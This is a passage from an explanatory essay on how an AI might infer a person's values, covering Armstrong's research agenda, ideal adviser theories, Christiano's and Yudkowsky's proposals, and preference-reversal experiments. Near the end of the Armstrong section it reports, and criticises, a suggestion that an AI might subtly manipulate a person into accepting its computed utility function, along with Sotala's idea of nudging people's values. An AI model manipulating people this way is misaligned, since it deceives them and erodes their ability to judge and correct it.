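Armstrong expects this part of the work to depend on neuroscience, for example studies in which people note down their thoughts while researchers record changes in their brains. He also allows indirect evidence, such as what people say, which is a good guide to their mental models when they have no reason to lie.

### Short hypothetical questions

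A person isn't thinking about most of their preferences at any given moment. Armstrong notes in *One-step hypothetical preferences* that while writing, he is thinking about how to explain his ideas and not about his political beliefs or taste in music, though he could bring those to mind if asked.

The AI therefore has to ask, or predict what the person would answer if asked. But questions can change people's values and even create new ones. *A small example of one-step hypotheticals* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a person's attitude to a violin, which the AI could ask one or two questions about at most before the attitude changed and "tainted" any further answers. A commenter wondered whether the earlier answers might be the tainted ones, since the person had thought less when giving them. Armstrong's rule favours the person as they are before the conversation, and somebody who values reflection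 could reasonably choose a different rule.

He calls the permitted questions one-step hypotheticals. "Imagine that you and your family are in space" is acceptable, but a long description that could sway the listener is not. The AI also has to separate simple answers from composite ones. In *Simple and composite partial preferences*, he considers whether people should risk their lives to save a medieval relic from a French cathedral. His answer is composite because it draws on the relic's historical importance, the feelings of religious people, the number of people who would enjoy seeing it and a 10% chance of ten deaths, so the AI would have to record it as several preferences.

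Suppose it asks the manager whether her brother should take a pill that would stop criticism from ever hurting him. She immediately says yes, with a weight of 4. Armstrong would reduce this weight, because the situation is unfamiliar and the usual connotations no longer hold. With the pill, her brother could lose his colleagues' respect and feel fine about it, and she has never had to consider whether their respect or his feeling fine matters more. People also make factual mistakes about distant situations, for example by expecting a success to satisfy them for longer than it will.

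The agenda has no formula for the reduction, so suppose the weight falls to 1. Armstrong states that the penalty is an assumption of the procedure, and it applies even if the manager is entirely certain of her answer.

### Adding the preferences together

The AI now groups similar preferences and generalises each one so that it can be used to rank all possible worlds by one narrow criterion. A fear of a particular alley might become a general aversion to violence and theft. The AI then puts the preferences on a common scale. Armstrong uses a scale on which the best outcome scores 1 and the average outcome scores 0, though he has not found one with all the formal properties he would like. Finally, the AI multiplies each preference by its weight and adds the results.

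The manager's example has eight possible outcomes, which depend on three facts: whether her brother hears about the faults, whether he looks foolish in public and whether he takes the pill. Each preference is satisfied in half of the outcomes, so it scores 1 when satisfied and −1 otherwise. If she criticises him in the meeting and there is no pill, the total with the pill at its reduced weight is 2 − 3 − 1 = −2. The table gives the totals for five of the eight outcomes. Its last column gives the totals after the next step, which reduces the pill's weight to 0.

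| Outcome | Pill weight 4 | Pill weight 1 | Pill weight 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pill; she criticises him in the meeting | −5 | −2 | −1 |
| No pill; she supports him and never mentions the faults | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| No pill; she supports him and explains the faults in private | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Pill; she criticises him in the meeting | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| Pill; she supports him and explains the faults in private | 9 | 6 | 5 |

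At a weight of 4, the AI would rather drug the brother and have her criticise him in public than leave him undrugged and have her speak to him in private. At a weight of 1, it prefers the private conversation. Armstrong expects the sum to produce compromises like this conversation, because two preferences are rarely exact opposites. Sometimes no compromise is available, as when the manager has to vote on the plan in front of the team, and the sum then favours loyalty because 3 is more than 2.

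Armstrong considers preferences about the kind of person one wants to be, or identity preferences, more fragile than other preferences. By default, he therefore combines them with a "smoothmin", a smoothed version of taking the lowest score, which stops the AI from completely sacrificing one of them for the others. In *Relative exchange rate between preferences*, he also suggests that the AI should work out how the person trades preferences off and find a general formula that smooths out the noise.

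Armstrong's *Toy model piece 5* describes a flaw in simple addition. Suppose a person prefers A to B, A to C, and B to each of C, D and E, all with a weight of 1. If each comparison adds ½ to the winner and subtracts ½ from the loser, A scores 1 for its two wins, and B scores 1 for its three wins and one loss. They tie, although the person prefers A to B. If the person also prefers B to F, B overtakes A just because it appears in more comparisons.

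Armstrong's replacement looks for the utilities whose gaps come closest to the stated weights. When every preference compares only two outcomes, it minimises an "energy":

E(U) = Σ wᵢ (wᵢ − [U(better) − U(worse)])², with the sum taken over all the preferences.

In the example, the comparisons of A with B, B with C, and A with C each require a gap of 1, but all three cannot hold at once. The best fit puts A above B by 2/3 and B above C by 2/3, so A is 4/3 above C. D and E are each 1 below B. For the manager, the new method gives the same ranking as addition and halves the gaps, because her three preferences concern separate facts.

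Armstrong tested the whole procedure on an imaginary robot in *Full toy model for preference learning*. The robot takes blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt and sorts them into bins. It has preferences about where on the belt an egg should be, but none that compares the belt with anywhere else. To compare them, the procedure gives positions on the belt and positions elsewhere the same average utility. As a result, some positions on the belt get a positive score, although common sense suggests that an egg on the belt should never count as a gain.

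### Meta-preferences and the check for disasters

The robot also prefers that only the bins should matter, and this removes the odd scores. This is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have or how to weigh them. In Armstrong's procedure, meta-preferences raise or lower the weights of the preferences below them, but no weight can fall below zero. Suppose the manager doesn't want to be someone who would alter people to make her own life easier, with a weight of 2. This cancels her preference for the pill, which the AI had already reduced from a weight of 4 to 1. Without that reduction, the preference would have kept a weight of 2, and the AI would still favour giving her brother the pill. The outcome therefore depends on how large a penalty the designers chose.

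A person can also have meta-preferences about the procedure. Many people want their long-term goals to count for more than the cake in front of them, and a philosopher may want extra weight for general principles. *Toy model #6* treats reasoning the same way, as one method a person may want to use to resolve conflicts. Armstrong notes there that people don't always change their views when they can't find the flaw in an argument, and that we wouldn't always want them to. To avoid loops, each meta-preference may refer only to those below it. Some can't be ordered this way. For example, "all simple meta-preferences should count for less" is itself simple, so it applies to itself. The agenda doesn't solve these cases.

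With the pill's weight at zero, the function neither rewards nor penalises drugging the brother, which is still worrying. Armstrong's main protection against such results is to include all of a person's preferences, which he thinks would number in the millions. If the manager strongly objects to drugging people without their consent, that objection lowers the score of any outcome in which it happens. If a bad extrapolation from her views on pain and autonomy favoured killing everyone, her strong preference against killing everyone would counteract it.

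He would also have the designers, or an AI, check the finished function. He admits this is odd, because U_H is supposed to contain everything the person cares about, which seems to leave no standard for judging it a disaster. He answers that some concerns don't fit the format of partial preferences, such as the fear of a world that looks wonderful but is secretly terrible. In practice, the check would often rely on the designers' judgement, since most people have never thought about how to combine their preferences.

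### Why build a utility function at all

Armstrong wants a utility function because it is stable, though he doesn't think human preferences resemble one. Someone who notices that their preferences are circular has a reason to change them, and where they end up may depend on chance. For example, a diner who trades chocolate mousse for cherry pie, and cherry pie for maple pie, may refuse to trade back to the mousse and end up with maple pie just because of the order of the offers. Armstrong expects people to gain much more control over their own minds, and he would rather fix their values deliberately than let them drift.

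This argument is weaker for a person who wants to keep changing. Armstrong replies that a utility function can include even a wish for one's preferences to depend on the order of events. That is true, but as with Herb's shares, the fact that a utility function can represent any behaviour does not show what to put in it.

Armstrong describes U_H as something designers construct, because he doubts that a true version exists for them to discover. In *A theory of human values*, he writes that he would defer to a specific theory of ethics if someone gave compelling reasons for it, but considers this very unlikely. He therefore aims for an "adequate" function, and hopes that many versions of the procedure would lead to acceptable results. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he gives the example of someone split 50–50 between a moral theory that maximises total happiness and one that maximises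 average happiness. A powerful AI would create a very different future if the split were 45–55. Armstrong thinks both futures should be good by that person's standards once the function includes the rest of their preferences.

No real AI could compute U_H exactly, and Armstrong expects the approximation to differ from it considerably. But he argues that even a poor approximation would avoid terrible outcomes. Suppose an AI considers ending all human relationships because relationships are sometimes painful. We can see that most people's preferences wouldn't endorse total loneliness, so a very intelligent AI trying to follow U_H should see it too. One commenter objected that Armstrong couldn't rely on the AI's intelligence if a separate procedure handed it a finished function. Armstrong explained that he would give the AI the definition of U_H and permitted ways of approximating it. The argument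 then applies to mistakes that humans would recognise as mistakes, but it offers less protection in the pill case, where the manager's first reaction was to say yes.

### Sotala's alternative: concepts with feelings attached

Sotala also looks for values inside the mind, but starts from how people learn. Sotala suggests that the brain groups situations that have led to reward, and that the resulting concepts become valuable for their own sake. Sotala defines human values as mental representations with a positive or negative feeling attached, and the feeling depends on context. For example, someone walking alone at night may suddenly find a familiar route unpleasant, because fear has made them see the streets as either safe or dangerous.

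This fits the manager well, since a single concept of frankness can feel right to her in the office and wrong at her parents' table. Armstrong uses a person's preferences at one moment, whereas Sotala expects the brain to keep updating its values as new experiences bring new rewards.

An AI using Sotala's definition would work out what the person finds rewarding, map their concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank outcomes. For an unfamiliar outcome, it could predict how rewarding the person would find living in it. Relying on this prediction alone would favour drugs and brain alterations that make everything rewarding, so Sotala also has the AI judge its own actions by the person's existing values and rule out altering their brain if they wouldn't approve.

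When feelings conflict, the AI would predict how the person would resolve the conflict. Sotala borrows the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account, in which people consider each side in turn until one feels right. The order in which they consider a series of dilemmas could change their conclusions. Sotala sees this as an opportunity, because the AI could nudge people towards values that are easier to satisfy, if their current values allow it. Armstrong designed his procedure to prevent that kind of influence.

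Sotala says the idea isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions and doesn't fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires. The brain processes liking and wanting separately, and the idea relies more on liking, a choice Sotala calls a preliminary conjecture.

### Objections and replies

Armstrong originally wrote that standard machine learning should already be able to generalise partial preferences. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to these debates, replied that he values positive conscious experiences but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains any. He considered this a very hard philosophical problem and suggested working out what people do when they "do philosophy", so that an AI could learn to do it. Armstrong answered that the problem belonged to symbol grounding and agreed that machine learning could not yet solve it. This moves the difficulty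 to an earlier step but doesn't reduce it. When purple cubes arrive on the toy robot's belt, the robot could ignore them, treat them as partly red or give them their own bin, and its original preferences don't determine which it should do.

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* makes a related point about the level at which the AI describes a person. Wanting to be healthy and wanting one's organs to stay in a certain condition lead to the same choices today. With better technology, someone who wants to be healthy might happily become a cyborg, while someone who wants their organs to stay as they are would refuse. A commenter proposed that the AI find every reasonable generalisation, invent cases where these lead to different choices, and ask the person about them. The critic doubted that people would answer well, because they contradict themselves about unfamiliar cases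 and don't spend enough time thinking about them.

Armstrong advises avoiding worlds in which our moral categories break down, because he thinks a very bad outcome is more likely there than a very good one. His advice allows for advanced technology. The characters in *Star Trek* have plenty of it, but they face choices that we understand. This precaution seems sensible, but it narrows the proposal, which would then apply to a superintelligent AI only as long as the AI kept the world recognisable.

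Another reader asked how the AI would represent the function's input, and whether that input would include the AI's own internal state. Armstrong defines U_H over states of the world and of the person, including their history, so that it can cover preferences such as not speaking ill of the dead. An AI can improve its model of the world as it learns, but U_H is fixed from the start and might refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. The agenda leaves such questions of ontology to other research.

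The critic also objects to how many parts Armstrong designed by hand. In image recognition, large models with a lot of computing power did better than systems built from human-designed features, and the same may happen here. Armstrong replies that researchers can check whether a program has recognised an image, but no one has a correct utility function to compare with U_H. More data can't show whether the procedure has oversimplified someone's values, so he designs it to rule out oversimplification. The critic's doubts about meta-preferences are harder to answer. People often propose principles for combining their preferences that would be disastrous if an AI followed them, and in Armstrong's procedure such principles can change everything below them.

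Armstrong worries most about what happens when the AI presents its result, since he expects people to reject almost any account of their values simply because it came from a machine. He compares this to the self-referential statements in Gödel's theorems, because the person in effect prefers whichever procedure the AI didn't use. Involving the person in the construction might help. He also suggested that if the function seemed safe enough, we might want the AI to subtly manipulate the person into accepting it. A commenter pointed out that anyone who discovered this would trust the AI less. Such manipulation is also hard to reconcile with his efforts elsewhere to stop the AI from influencing its own evidence.

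The procedure corrects false beliefs but not bad values. If someone wants to date a particular person because they expect it to bring happiness and respect, the AI records happiness and respect as the person's preferences, and discourages the relationship if it would bring neither. But a cruel person's utility function would still favor cruelty. Armstrong suggests removing the desire to harm others when combining many people's functions, though he finds the boundary unclear, since most people enjoy beating an opponent at chess. An AI that serves only one person never combines functions, so whoever builds it would have to choose the person carefully or override some of their preferences.

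### What became of the agenda

Armstrong published the agenda as version 0.9 and described it as a prerelease. He put the chance that this approach could achieve alignment at a little over 10%, and the chance that some of the ideas would help other methods at 95%. For the toy model, he had hoped to use an existing machine learning agent with several overlapping models of the world, but he couldn't find one that was transparent enough, so he made up the robot and its preferences. He also assumed that the AI succeeds in telling important differences from noise.

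Armstrong continued to work on inferring preferences. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) again argue that actions are insufficient evidence of preferences, because irrelevant changes in how options are presented can influence people. By September 2022, when the podcast AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) came out, he was treating the underdefinedness of human values as one case of a more general problem, which was how an AI could extend any of its concepts sensibly to new situations. Other examples were "mass" in physics and "hot dog" in pictures.

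## Philosophical arguments for letting an idealised version of the person decide

Armstrong builds his utility function from a person's current preferences, and chose not to ask what a wiser version of them would want. Other proposals take a person's values to be what an idealised version of them would conclude with more knowledge, more time and clearer thoughts. The manager who hasn't decided between candour and loyalty could leave the choice to a version of herself who has thought it through.

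### From desires to an ideal adviser

Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, trace the idea back to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick in 1874. Its supporters want to explain what is good for a person by what that person desires, without assuming that anything is good independently. The theory grew more complicated as philosophers found counterexamples. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes roughly these stages:

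1. Something is good for a person if they desire it. This fails when someone wants to drink from a glass because they think the bleach in it is water.
2. It is good for them if they would desire it with full information about it. But information about two films doesn't tell a person how each film would affect them.
3. It is good for them if they would desire it after experiencing every life open to them, with the intelligence to understand it all. But such a person has different needs. Someone going to the cinema has reason to look up the times, and their fully informed self already knows them.
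4. It is good for them if their fully informed self, considering their actual situation, would want them to want it.

Peter Railton proposed the last version in 1986. Philosophers call it an ideal adviser theory because the informed self can advise looking up the film times without wanting to do so itself.

Shemmer points out that the theory doesn't explain how the adviser should adjust its own desires to suit the person. An adviser with a trained palate wants fine wine, but knows that the person wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price. If we tell the adviser to recommend whatever benefits the person, we rely on the idea of benefit that the theory is meant to explain.

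The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who bases a person's good on desires should prefer idealised desires to actual ones. He compares this to charging a watch's battery, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery couldn't make the reading wrong. In *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009), Sobel answers that information lets people respond to the options as they really are. For example, someone comparing ice creams can rinse their mouth between flavours and vary the order without knowing in advance which flavour ought to win. This is a good reason to correct the manager's beliefs about how criticism would affect her brother, but a weaker reason to expect an answer about how to weigh candour against loyalty, because she could know all the facts and still be undecided.

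### Christiano's emulated deliberator

An AI needs a more exact definition than "what you would want if you were wiser". Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, offered one. It works roughly as follows:

1. Record a particular person's brain activity, and define a model of their brain as the result of an exhaustive search for a model that explains the recordings.
2. Describe a hypothetical environment in which this emulated person has a computer of unlimited power.
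3. Let the emulated person think for as long as they need. They can make their surroundings pleasant, copy themselves and build a community to help.
4. Take whatever they finally output as the utility.

The output is a single number, which the AI tries to maximise. The emulated people can use their computer to work out what the real AI does, and return a high number if they approve.

No physical computer could run this process, so the AI has to reason about how it would turn out. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is exact although nobody can count them. Mathematicians can still estimate that about one in 9 × 10^29 of the numbers below that limit is prime. Similarly, an AI might conclude, without simulating any of the emulated person's thoughts, that the person would almost certainly reject torture, and so avoid torturing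 anyone.

One reader doubted that the formal definition supports such conclusions. The designers could replace the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and define the recordings as whatever data match the code. The definition would still identify the same person, but an AI could not learn from it what that person thinks about torture. Christiano hoped that an AI would realise it could learn about the definition by watching or asking people.

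*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the definition leaves all the substantive work to the emulated people. It proposes that researchers identify the human decision procedure themselves and then idealise it by the procedure's own criteria. Christiano considered the delegation an advantage, because an emulated person with centuries available has more time for philosophy than people facing a possible catastrophe.

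The designers would still have to choose whose brain to model, at what point in that person's life, in what surroundings and for how long. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that each of these choices could change the result. Its author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But the capacity to feel hunger may be part of why people care about the suffering of others.

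The emulated person might also change in ways nobody intended. They would soon realise that they were hypothetical, and Christiano expected this to alter their view of how much hypothetical people matter. Readers worried that someone with complete control over their surroundings would spend the time on pleasure and never answer the question. Christiano described the definition as the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not present it as an adequate solution.

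Christiano later changed the definition. One variant, in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, uses how good the person would judge each action, rather than each possible world, to be after idealised reflection. Worlds are so large and complex that we might have to become very different people to evaluate them, while actions are "close to home".

A more recent version replaces the emulated deliberator with people living in the real world. Christiano's reasons are that an AI able to gain power might still be unable to reason about such an abstract definition, and that hypothetical people very unlike real ones might reach bad conclusions. In the new version, the AI predicts what people under its protection would say they want for their own future. They can leave questions to people living slightly later, who can do the same. Ideally, they could not tell from their own lives that they were part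 of a definition.

Christiano doubts the strongest form of this can work. Someone late in the chain may recognise that an early decision was a mistake and still not report it, because correcting it would mean they never exist.

### Extrapolating one person's volition

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), has the designers specify how to improve on the person's thinking. He introduced it in 2004 for humanity as a whole, and Muehlhauser and Williamson call the single-person form Personal CEV. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* lists three ways to extrapolate what an individual wants:

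- More knowledge. Someone who asks for orange juice would accept lemonade if they knew the juice had run out.
- More arguments. Someone who wants revenge on a family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations.
- More self-knowledge, and to some degree more self-control. Someone campaigning to ban green shoes might stop if they could see how much of their motive was bitterness towards the people who wear them.

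In a comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's article, Yudkowsky explains how an AI might do this. The AI builds a model that predicts the person's decisions. It then separates what the person values for its own sake from what they believe, replaces their beliefs with its own more accurate ones, and runs the model again. The original model predicts that the person will drink the bleach, but with the corrected beliefs it predicts that they would choose water. He compares the need for such a procedure to chess, where telling a computer to make "good moves" is useless, but defining a good move as one that leads to a win gives programmers something to approximate.

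Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem is a problem for the second step, because accurate prediction doesn't show which parts of the model are values and which are errors. Yudkowsky also expects the model to be messy, and thinks extracting a coherent utility function from it will take more than adding knowledge and running the model forward.

Arbital considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI could offer all three at once, predict which one they would enjoy most, or let them choose and just make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. It could also work out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer varies wildly with how the AI explains this, Arbital recommends going back to one of the other methods. That is sensible for pizza, but for more important choices those methods could also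 give different results, and the designers would have to pick one.

### Sobel's argument about judging lives

Both proposals depend on an idealised self who can compare very different lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. The central argument has these steps:

1. The idealised self has to judge every life open to the person accurately.
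2. Only someone who has lived certain lives can judge them.
3. Living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.
4. If the idealised self lives the lives one after another, the earlier ones therefore distort its experience of the later ones.
5. If it forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all its memories at the end, it has to judge the lives by remembering them. Remembering a life from a new point of view may be very different from living it.
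6. So neither method produces a self who can judge every life accurately.

For example, a hermit may be content in a way that seems bleak to someone who remembers it after also raising a family.

Sobel adds that recovering so many memories could drive the idealised self insane. Having known perfection, it might also conclude that the actual person would be better off dead, much as we might think we would be better off dead after an accident that severely damaged our mind. Its views would also change over time, so we would need to know which of them to follow.

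Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* rejects the first premise because any moral theory can go wrong in some possible situation, so requiring a judge who never errs would rule out every theory. A commenter pointed out that we can easily tell that a day reading a good book is better than a day being beaten by angry baboons. Gwern also describes replies by other philosophers. Stephen Campbell would compare lives in pairs, award points, and accept a rough ranking. Anton Tupa denies the second premise because he thinks someone can judge a life from facts about it without taking up its point of view.

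Muehlhauser and Williamson reply that a philosopher defining a person's good needs a plausible answer in every case, while designers only need a method that gives an AI enough information to produce a good future. This is a reasonable reply for choices like the one between the book and the baboons. It is less reassuring for a superintelligent AI, which would search for the lives that score highest, and these might be among the ones an imperfect judge understands least.

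### How one person can become two idealised selves

The order of experiences can affect the verdict even if every experience is informative. Suppose a nurse gives contemplation and service equal weights of 0.5. To become better informed, she spends one year in a monastery and another in a field hospital. Each year moves her weights halfway towards caring only about the value she lived by that year.

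| Path | Weight on contemplation at the start | After one year | After two years | What she then prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monastery, then hospital | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | Service |
| Hospital, then monastery | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | Contemplation |

Two idealised versions of the same woman have each lived both as a hospital worker and in a monastery, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning. Yet an AI advised by the first would find her a job in a hospital, while one advised by the second would find her a place in a monastery.

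If she keeps alternating, the weight she puts on contemplation settles at about 0.67 after each year in the monastery and 0.33 after each year in the hospital, so more experience doesn't stop her preference from depending on where she has just been. If the first year instead closed her mind to the second, her preference would favour whichever life she tried first. Someone whose views moved by less each year would eventually reach a stable view, but that view could still depend on where they began.

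### Whether the adviser speaks for the person

The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the idealised self may be too different from the actual person to have authority over them. Norlin (1995) describes two arguments in a review of her article.

The first argument starts from the premise that what is good for a person must connect with what they care about. Suppose someone freely points out their friends' faults. Their idealised self, acting as adviser, has to empathise with the friends to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. If the actual person has no empathy, the adviser's wishes may not move them, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order the dessert that a chocolate-loving version of them would want.

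Rosati's second argument is that an ideal adviser may be impossible. Choosing between a life spent attending to other people's feelings and one spent stubbornly ignoring them also means choosing which sensibilities to develop, whereas tasting two flavours of ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes. An adviser that could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own, and so no basis for preferring either.

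Norlin replies that Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that it can't exist. We could also define full information as everything the person is capable of knowing. This keeps the adviser closer to the person but makes it less useful to a superintelligent AI, whose options may include things the person could never understand. Beaulieu answers Rosati in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* by counting personal ideals among a person's motivations. A blunt person who would like to be kinder then already has a reason to listen to an empathetic adviser.

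Shemmer raises a case that doesn't depend on what motivates the person. The idealised self converts to a religion, a choice the evidence permits but doesn't require, and wants the actual person to convert too. The actual person has no good reason to do so, even after learning of this wish. The nurse is in a similar position, since nothing she learned in either place required her to prefer one life to the other.

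Shemmer considers limiting the adviser to recommendations that the person could reasonably accept, if only on the word of someone they have good reason to trust. This limit would rule out the conversion, but Shemmer argues that the theory would then no longer fit our ordinary idea of what is good for a person.

### A parliament of idealised selves

If a person has many idealised selves, the AI could let them negotiate. Muehlhauser and Williamson adapt this reply from a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate versions of the person from different starting times and along different paths, appoint some of them to a parliament, and let them vote and trade. It could then combine their conflicting advice without requiring any member to live every life or undergo amnesia.

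Muehlhauser and Williamson acknowledge several remaining problems. Some members may still think the actual person is better off dead. No member has lived all the lives, so each may misjudge what the others value. If most paths lead to insanity, a randomly selected parliament would consist mostly of insane members. Accurate simulations might also be people, with claims on whoever created them.

The nurse's two selves would give contemplation an average weight of (0.375 + 0.625) / 2 = 0.5, the same weight she started with. They might agree on hospital work with long retreats, which could suit her better than either life. But if she can choose only one, their votes are tied. Adding a third self who also went to the hospital first would create a majority for the monastery, so whoever chooses the selves could decide the outcome.

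The rules also have to specify what happens if the members can't agree. In Bostrom's original version, a randomly chosen member then becomes dictator. Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital in 2023 accepting Thomas Cederborg's criticism of this rule. Suppose one member in a hundred wants a world that the others consider 100 times as bad as a good world is good. If they fail to agree, the expected value for the others is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. The hostile member can therefore demand all the resources in return for not making things worse.

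Yudkowsky worried about people who want to harm others. In a parliament of one person's idealised selves, a member who despised ordinary human life could have the same bargaining power.

### Agreement between paths as a test

A more cautious AI could act only on conclusions that nearly all of the paths share. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, as described on Arbital, the AI should similarly leave alone any matter on which different people's extrapolated wishes don't cohere. If those wishes cohere on nothing, the designers have probably chosen a bad method of extrapolation.

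Applied to the nurse alone, this test would separate her firm preferences from her unsettled ones. Both of her idealised selves would presumably object to being drugged or imprisoned, so the AI could rule those out. It would have to leave the choice between the monastery and the hospital to her. The test is therefore useful for preventing disasters, but it doesn't produce a complete utility function.

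Agreement among a person's idealised selves is also weak evidence if the paths that led to it share a flaw. A persuasive but mistaken argument might eventually convince every version of the person, whatever they read or experienced first. People with few settled views risk little by adopting whatever their idealised selves agree on, but people with strong convictions might have to give up something they consider worth defending.

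### Letting the actual person choose

All these replies require someone to decide which kinds of reflection count. If the designers use whatever procedure the person favours now, the person may be torn between several, and any procedure they favour counts as correct just because they favour it. If the designers instead ask which procedure the idealised person would favour, they must already have chosen a way to idealise the person.

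The idealised self's approval of the process that created it doesn't show that the process was good, because a brainwashed person may also approve of the brainwashing. There is also no obvious point at which to stop the process. Even if a group of copies spent a century checking the person's reasoning, a larger group might have found another mistake.

Some philosophers therefore give the actual person the final choice. She considers her possible idealised selves and decides whose judgement to follow, much as someone might appoint a trustee. The nurse may see more of herself in the version who prefers the hospital. That choice then becomes part of her starting point, so idealised selves developed from her a year later will take account of her commitment and what she would lose by abandoning it.

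One objection is that the person seems a poor judge of her idealised selves, because we idealised her to correct her ignorance and confusion. Defenders reply that all of these selves are already well informed and consistent, so any choice among them is reasonable. That may be true for a person deciding how to live.

Letting the nurse choose among her idealised selves is harder to turn into an objective for an AI. She can't meet them all, so the AI would have to predict whom she would choose, and her choice could depend on how the AI describes them or on her mood that day. Some of them might also want things they can't explain to her. She would then have to decide whether to trust a self she doesn't understand or settle for a future she can understand.

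Her choice could also create her values instead of revealing them. If so, neither idealised self was right about what she valued before she chose, and an AI that computed her utility function in advance would be making the choice for her.

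## Laboratory experiments on how presentation changes choices

The nurse's choice between her two idealised selves might reveal her values or create them. Psychologists and economists have argued about the same question since the 1970s, mostly over much smaller choices, such as which of two bets to play. The argument began when experimenters found that people often choose differently when the same outcomes are presented in a different way. Anyone who wants to infer a utility function from choices needs to know how large these effects are, whether other researchers can reproduce them, and whether they fade as people gain experience.

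### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Suppose a person can play one of two bets. The safe bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are almost the same, at $3.95 and $3.94.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bets and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male undergraduates to choose between a safe bet, with a high chance of a small win, and a long shot, with a low chance of a larger win, in each of several pairs. About an hour later, the students stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. If a single utility function guided both answers, they would ask more for the bet they had chosen. But 127 of them (73%) asked more for the long shot in every case where they had chosen the safe bet. These students were not simply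 indifferent, since they rated the strength of their preferences at about 3 on a scale from 1 to 4, and their ratings were as high for the choices they later contradicted as for the others.

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two bets. To price an attractive bet, they start with the amount they could win and reduce it to allow for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. When they choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, so the odds and the possible losses count for more. A further experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this. When the long shot had the larger possible loss, students chose the safe bet 73% of the time, compared with 34% when the safe bet had the larger possible loss. The size of the possible loss did not affect their prices. The size of the possible win affected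 their prices but not their choices.

Simple random mistakes can't explain the results. Suppose that each student has one true ranking of the two bets, that a fraction p of the rankings favour the safe bet, and that students sometimes slip when choosing or pricing. These slips would cause reversals in both directions. In the first experiment, students chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that no value of p fits the data, because p(1 − p) would have to equal 0.295 and its maximum is 0.25, when p is a half.

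This calculation assumes that mistakes are as likely to favour one bet as the other. Alós–Ferrer, Granić and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Reversals*, combine random error with a tendency to overprice long shots. They found that people take longer over choices that they later contradict with their prices, as we would expect if they found the two bets almost equally attractive. Collins and James (2015) also attribute the reversals to both random choice and the difference between choosing and pricing. Random error therefore seems to partly explain the reversals, but people would still need to treat long shots differently when they price them.

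Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested whether people would be more consistent with real money at stake. They tested 14 students individually, played the bets with a roulette wheel, and paid out winnings of up to $8. Each student made every choice three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the third. Six students reversed every time they had chosen the safe bet, and another five did so some of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among casino patrons and reported it in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

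The economists David Grether and Charles Plott describe their experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) as an attempt to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economic theory. They changed several features of the design and paid some participants according to their decisions, but preference reversals persisted. Reversals were even more common with real money, although later economists have questioned whether the usual way of counting them can support that comparison.

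### Lives saved and lives lost

Pricing a bet and choosing one are different tasks, but in framing experiments people do the same task with differently worded options. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people to imagine a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of this group, 72% chose the certain programme. Another 155 people read that 400 would die under the certain programme, while the other had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this second group chose the certain programme, although its outcome was the same. If the two groups were alike, at least half of these people would have chosen differently had they read the other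 version.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each extra gain or loss matters less than the one before. Suppose the value of saving x lives is x^0.88, a formula they later fitted to choices about money. Saving 200 people is then worth 38% as much as saving 600, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 33% as much, so the certain programme wins. With deaths, the same formula makes 400 deaths 70% as bad as 600. A two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is only 67% as bad, so people take the risk. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.)

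The effect replicates well, though at a smaller size. In 2014, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples for *Investigating Variation in Replicability*. They found an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.60 between the two versions, compared with 1.13 in the original. This is roughly like raising the share of people who choose an option from 36% to 64%. The effect was statistically significant in 86% of the samples and did not differ noticeably between countries or between online and laboratory studies. In 2022, Im and Chen found an effect of similar size among more than 100,000 people in 49 countries.

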